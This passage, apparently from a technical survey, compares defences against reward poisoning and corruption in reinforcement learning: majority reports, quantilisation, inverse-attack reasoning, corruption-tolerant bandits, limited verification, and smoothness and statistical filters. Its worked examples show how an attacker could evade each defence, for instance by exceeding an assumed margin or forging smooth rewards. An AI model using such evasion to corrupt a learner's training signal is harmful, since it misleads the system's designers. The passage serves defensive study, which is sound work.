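The robot learns about the shower only while standing in it, where the sensor is faulty. Everitt and colleagues therefore let the agent learn about a state while it is in other states, for instance by watching an expert or from a person's occasional careful evaluations.

Suppose each room now gives the robot a report on both rooms, and both reports put the kitchen at 0 and the shower at 1. If faults depend only on where the robot is standing, these reports can be wrong only if both rooms are faulty. A robot that knows at most one is faulty can conclude that the shower is worth 1. If the reports disagreed, it would know that one room was faulty but not which, and would need a third report to decide.

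An agent can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward from a place known to be safe. It can also do so from more than 2*q* places if at most *q* can be faulty, because the majority is then always right. The proof assumes that the agent explores at random and gives a finite but very large bound on the time this takes. With ten states, two actions and an average of at most five steps between any two states, the bound is about 20 million steps.

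The majority of sources is right only if they fail independently. That is plausible for broken sensors, but an attacker on a channel that carries every report could falsify them all in the same way, leaving the agent no better off than with a single source.

Without a second source, an agent can limit the damage by *quantilisation*, choosing at random among the states that look good instead of always taking the best-looking one. If 100 states have high readings and two of those are false, a random choice lands on a false one 2% of the time, while an agent that seeks the highest reading may stay in a false one forever. Everitt and colleagues find that this helps when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. The drawback is that the agent usually ends up in a typical good state rather than the best one.

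Random errors are easier to handle. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* estimates how often each true reward appears as some other value and corrects for it, much like the corrections for noisy verifiers. The method assumes the errors follow a random pattern the learner can estimate, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility result.

### Working backwards from the attack

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker solves the problem Rakhsha and colleagues described: find the smallest change to the rewards that makes the target policy win by a margin ε. The agent sees only the poisoned rewards $\hat R$. It considers every true reward function *R* that this attack would have turned into $\hat R$, and picks the policy whose worst return across them is highest:

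$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{R}\ \rho_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat R = \text{Attack}(R, \pi^\dagger, \epsilon)$$

Here $\rho_R(\pi)$ is the return of policy π under *R*, scaled by 1 − γ. The agent can identify the target policy π† because it is the best policy under the poisoned rewards.

In an invented task with one state and two actions, the true rewards are 0 for action X and 1 for action Y. The attacker wants the agent to choose X, with X's reward appearing 0.1 higher than Y's. The smallest change that achieves this, measured by the sum of squares, raises X's reward by 0.55 and lowers Y's by the same amount, so the agent sees 0.55 for X and 0.45 for Y.

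An attacker who wants the smallest change stops as soon as the margin is reached, so it is suspicious if action Y trails X by exactly 0.1. The attacker may have raised X's reward and lowered Y's by the same unknown amount α, making the true rewards 0.55 − α for X and 0.45 + α for Y. Always choosing X could then be arbitrarily bad, while always choosing Y earns at least 0.45. Choosing each half the time earns an average of exactly 0.5 whatever α is, which is the highest average that can be guaranteed. The defended agent gets 0.5, compared with 0 for an agent that trusts the observed rewards and 1 for one that knows the true rewards.

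In larger tasks, Banihashem and colleagues find the defence policy with a linear program. They prove that the policy's true return is at least as high as its return calculated from the poisoned rewards, so the agent can compute a lower bound on its performance without knowing the true rewards.

The floor does not guarantee that the defence does better than following the attacker's policy. If actions don't affect which states come next, the defence roughly halves the loss from the attack, as in the example. But Banihashem and colleagues give a condition under which, for some true rewards, the defence does worse than the attacker's policy by an arbitrarily large margin.

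In a simulated chain of four states, the best policy scored 0.34 under the true rewards, the attacker's policy −0.42 and the defence policy 0.03. (The paper's caption swaps the true and poisoned scores for the attacker's policy, but only the reading given here fits the rest of the example.) The defence recovered about 60% of the loss. It also helped in a nine-state navigation task and an 18-state grid, as long as the agent did not underestimate the margin.

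### Misjudging the margin

An agent rarely knows the attacker's margin, so it has to assume an upper limit on it. The table continues the invented example with two possible limits and gives the agent's true average reward.

| Situation | Assumed limit 0.2 | Assumed limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with a margin of 0.1; true rewards 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| No attack; true rewards 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

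Banihashem and colleagues prove that, under attack, an agent that overestimates the margin ends up with the same policy as one given the exact margin. Underestimating it removes the protection completely, because the agent treats the gap of 0.1 as a real difference and follows the attacker's chosen policy. Without an attack, overestimating the margin makes the agent treat actions that really are close in value as possible signs of tampering, so it gives up some reward.

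An attacker who knows the limit can choose a margin above it. With a limit of 0.2, the attacker in the example could choose a margin of 0.3 and move each reward by 0.65 instead of 0.55. This makes the attack 18% larger, and the defence stops working. Banihashem and colleagues point out this weakness and leave the question of how attacker and defender would respond to each other to later work.

The defence also depends on finding exact ties. When Banihashem and colleagues added random noise to the poisoned rewards, the agent missed some of the altered actions and did worse, though still better than with no defence. Accepting approximate ties helped when the rewards were noisy but could hurt when they were not, because the agent then suspected actions that the attacker had not touched. Many real attacks would leave no ties. Xu and colleagues' attackers, for instance, subtract a fixed amount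 even when a smaller one would be enough. The defence also needs a table of states, and Banihashem and colleagues have not extended it to neural networks.

### Tolerating a limited amount of corruption

Another approach assumes a limit, *C*, on the total size of the attack but nothing about its form. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) and Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) designed bandit algorithms that take this approach. Banihashem and colleagues describe similar algorithms for episodic tasks, where an attacker can corrupt a limited number of episodes in any way.

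A simplified calculation, not taken from those papers, shows what such a learner can achieve. Suppose it has two arms whose average rewards differ by 0.2, and the attacker can change the rewards by 100 in total. After the learner has played each arm *n* times, the attacker can have shifted the difference between their averages by at most 100/*n*. After 500 plays of each arm, the maximum shift is 0.2, which is not enough to reverse their order. By then the learner has lost 500 × 0.2 = 100 in reward by playing the worse arm.

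A larger gap between the arms means fewer plays but a higher cost for each, so the loss is *C* in every case. Apart from constants, the learner's regret has the form

$$\text{regret without corruption} + C.$$

Any learner's worst-case loss must grow at least in proportion to *C*, the total amount by which an attacker can change the rewards. Consider two tasks, one in which the left arm gives a reward of 1 and the right arm gives 0, and another in which these rewards are swapped. The attacker replaces every reward with 0 for the first *C* rounds, which changes the rewards by at most *C* in total. The learner sees only zeros in those rounds, so it behaves the same way in both tasks. In at least one task, it must therefore pick the wrong arm in at least half of those rounds on average, and lose at least *C*/2 in reward. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*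 (Rangi, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2022) refers to a lower bound of this order as already known.

In episodic tasks, two guarantees that look alike can offer very different protection, because the effect of the horizon depends on what *C* counts. If *C* counts corrupted episodes, each of *H* steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the same argument gives a loss of at least *CH*/2. A hundred corrupted episodes of 50 steps can then cause a loss of 2,500. If *C* instead adds up the changes to individual rewards, hiding a difference of *H* between two policies takes changes totalling up to *H*, and the loss stays in proportion to *C*.

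Matching the lower bound is also harder in long tasks. There are far too many policies for a learner to treat each one as an arm and try it, so it has to reuse data across policies. A false reward in one state then affects its estimate of every policy that passes through that state.

Tolerating corruption slows learning even when nobody attacks. The learner in the example has to play the worse arm 500 times before it can be sure, but it could usually stop sooner if it didn't have to allow for corruption. An algorithm that avoids this delay is vulnerable to attack. Rangi and colleagues prove that an attacker can force any bandit algorithm with regret of order log *T* into regret proportional to *T*, with expected changes to the rewards of only order log *T*. The natural logarithm of *T* is about 14 when *T* is a million and about 21 when *T* is a billion.

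In this model, the attacker sees which arm the learner has picked before changing the reward. Once the attacker has made the best arm look bad, the learner seldom plays it, so the attacker seldom has to change a reward. The same is true of attackers who change rewards only when the learner deviates from a target policy.

### Checking some rewards against a trusted source

Rangi and colleagues defend against poisoning by letting the learner verify a limited number of rewards, for example by comparing a reported sale with a bank record. The check must use a source the attacker can't reach.

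A standard calculation, again simpler than a full algorithm, gives an idea of how many checks a bandit needs. Suppose the learner checks *n* rewards from each of two arms, ignores all unchecked rewards and then commits to the arm with the higher average. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a gap of Δ between the arms, the probability of choosing the wrong one is at most $e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$. To bring this down to 1/*T*, the learner needs

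$$n = \frac{2\ln T}{\Delta^2}$$

checks per arm. With a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds, that is about 690 per arm, or 0.14% of the rounds in total. With a billion rounds, it rises only to about 1,040. The number of checks does not depend on *C* at all, because false rewards that the learner ignores can't mislead it. A learner that doesn't know the gap can keep checking until the difference between the averages is clearly larger than chance would explain.

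Rangi and colleagues show that when the total corruption *C* is large, a learner with limited checking can beat the lower bound of order *C* that applies without checks.

Longer tasks need more checks when rewards are noisy, because small errors in the average rewards add up over the horizon. If each action in each state always gives the same true reward, one check per state-action pair is enough, or 200 checks for 100 states and two actions. With noisy rewards, a learner with an action gap of 0.2 and γ = 0.9 has to know each average reward to within 0.01 to meet Zhang and colleagues' threshold. That works out to about 53,000 checks per pair for 99% confidence across all 200 pairs, or 10.6 million in total. At γ = 0.99, it takes a hundred times as many.

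This is a worst case, since a learner could concentrate on the states it visits. But no table of checks will cover all the states in a task given to a neural network. For such tasks, the evidence comes from the experiments on faulty verifiers, where the share of correct verdicts a language model needed depended on how the verifier was flawed.

### Filtering out rewards that look wrong

A filter is easier to set up than a trusted source, but it relies on an assumption about what normal rewards look like. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that true rewards change gradually between nearby states and that false ones stand out as spikes. The designer sets a distance between each pair of states, and the true rewards of two states can differ by at most that distance.

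The algorithm ranks states by how much their rewards violate this rule. It then removes states one by one, starting with the largest violation, until no conflicts remain. For each removed state, the learner uses the lowest reward consistent with the remaining states.

Mancuso and colleagues tested this with PPO on two 5 × 5 grids where the true reward rises from 6 to 10 on the way to the goal. In a few false cells, which had lower true rewards, the agent observed a reward of 11. Without the filter, the agent settled in a false cell and earned a true return of 48 instead of 64. With the filter, it reached 64 on both grids. On the second grid, the best route passed through false cells, a case that their proof of optimality does not cover.

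| Grid | Episodes with true rewards, no filter | With true rewards and the filter | With false rewards and the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| False cells in two corners | 31,410 | 32,250 | 57,000 |
| False cells also on the best route | 45,310 | 51,750 | 94,380 |

The filter slowed learning by 3% and 14% when no rewards were poisoned, and roughly doubled the training needed when some were. Mancuso and colleagues warn that these measures of training time are noisy. They attribute most of the extra training to smaller differences between good and bad policies after the learner replaces the false rewards.

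These tests used fixed corruption, but an attacker who knew the filter's rule could choose false rewards that satisfy it. The agent starts in the bottom right corner and the goal is in the top left. The attacker could give every cell the reward it would have if the goal were in the bottom left. The rewards of neighbouring cells would still differ by at most 1, so the filter would detect nothing and the agent would learn to walk to the wrong corner.

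The rule can also reject uncorrupted rewards. In the five-cell game, suppose the designer allows rewards to differ by 0.25 per cell of distance and assigns each reward to the cell the agent enters. The goal's reward of 1 then conflicts with the −0.1 of all four other cells. Each of those cells conflicts only with the goal, so the filter would remove the goal's reward.

*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* uses a simpler filter to protect its wireless network. The filter limits every reward to the range from −2 to 2, then discards it if it is more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean of recently accepted rewards. The first mean and standard deviation come from ten clean rewards at the start of training, so the defence relies on the attacker arriving later.

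Under the sign-flipping attack, the agent's average data rate was higher and more stable with the filter than without it. The paper reports this only as curves. If those curves average only the rewards that passed the filter, removing flipped rewards would raise the average even if the filter did not improve the agent's learning.

The paper reports no test of the filter against its other attack, which shrinks rewards and would be harder to detect. For example, if accepted rewards average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the filter allows two standard deviations, it accepts rewards between 0.2 and 1.8. It would discard a reward that the attacker flipped from 1.6 to −1.6, but accept one halved to 0.8. Even a detected flip does some harm, because the attacker flips rewards only when the agent is doing well, and discarding those rewards removes the record of its successes.

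A strict filter also discards honest rewards. In the paper, a limit of one standard deviation worked well under attack, but it would remove about a third of honest rewards if they follow a bell curve. The remaining rewards would have about half the original standard deviation, so recalculating the limit from them would make the filter even stricter. Testing the filter without an attacker would show how much this matters.

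Other filters check for changes over time. If an attacker begins to lower an arm's rewards halfway through training, a statistical test can compare the arm's average rewards early and late in training. An attacker who applies the same forgery from the first round creates no such change.

### Defending against an attacker who adapts

The wireless attacker adapts to the agent's performance but not to the filter. Mancuso and colleagues' corruption does not adapt at all, and Banihashem and colleagues' attacker picks a margin without considering the limit the agent has assumed. None of these experiments therefore shows how the defence would fare against an attacker who had studied it.

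Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, treat the problem as a game of *T* rounds between a defender and an adaptive attacker. One of their two algorithms, Exp3-DARP, chooses the defence's parameter with Exp3, a bandit algorithm for rewards that an adversary controls. Each possible value of the parameter is an arm, and the defender gradually favours the values that have worked best while still trying the others.

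The defender's regret, compared with always using the best setting in hindsight, is provably of order √*T*, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and constants, the average regret per round is 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million. It has also been proved that, under some conditions on how rewards arrive, no algorithm can improve on this order.

This addresses the weakness in Banihashem and colleagues' defence, where a strategic attacker could exceed any fixed limit. But regret is measured against the best available setting of the defence, so if every setting performs badly against an attack, the defender can have almost no regret and still learn a bad policy.

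### Costs without an attack, and changes in timing

Defences protect against different threats, so choosing one requires some idea of the likely attack. Demontis and colleagues observed in 2021 that earlier surveys did not help designers match a defence to a threat. The table compares what each approach requires, its drawbacks when nobody attacks, and whether it would help if true rewards arrived at the wrong time. The last column is inferred from how each defence works, since all of them were designed for false reward values.

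| Approach | What it requires | Cost without an attack | Protection against misplaced rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reports (Everitt and colleagues) | A safe source, or a majority of honest ones | Collecting the reports | Yes, if each report names its state |
| Working backwards (Banihashem and colleagues) | An attacker who makes the smallest change, and a high enough limit on the margin | Lower return when actions are close in value | No |
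| Tolerating corruption | A limit on the total change | More plays of worse options | Only for a few misplaced rewards |
| Limited checks (Rangi and colleagues) | A source the attacker can't reach | The checks themselves | Yes, if a check asks what a particular action earned |
| Smoothness filter (Mancuso and colleagues) | Gradual true rewards and a suitable distance | 3% to 14% more episodes in two small grids | Only if the late reward stands out |
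| Statistical filter (wireless network) | A clean start and forged rewards that look unusual | Some honest rewards discarded | No, if late rewards have normal values |

A learner that tolerates corruption can treat a late reward as two false ones. If a reward of 1 arrives eight steps late, one step shows 0 instead of 1 and another shows 1 instead of 0, which adds 2 to the total change, *C*. This works when delays are occasional. But a game of Pong has at least 21 points, so delaying every reward adds at least 42 to *C* per game. *C* then grows for as long as training continues, and the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful.

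Time stamps that let the learner credit each reward to the right action handle delays with much less overhead, but they don't help if the reward is false. If rewards could be both late and forged, a system would need time stamps and one of the defences against false values.
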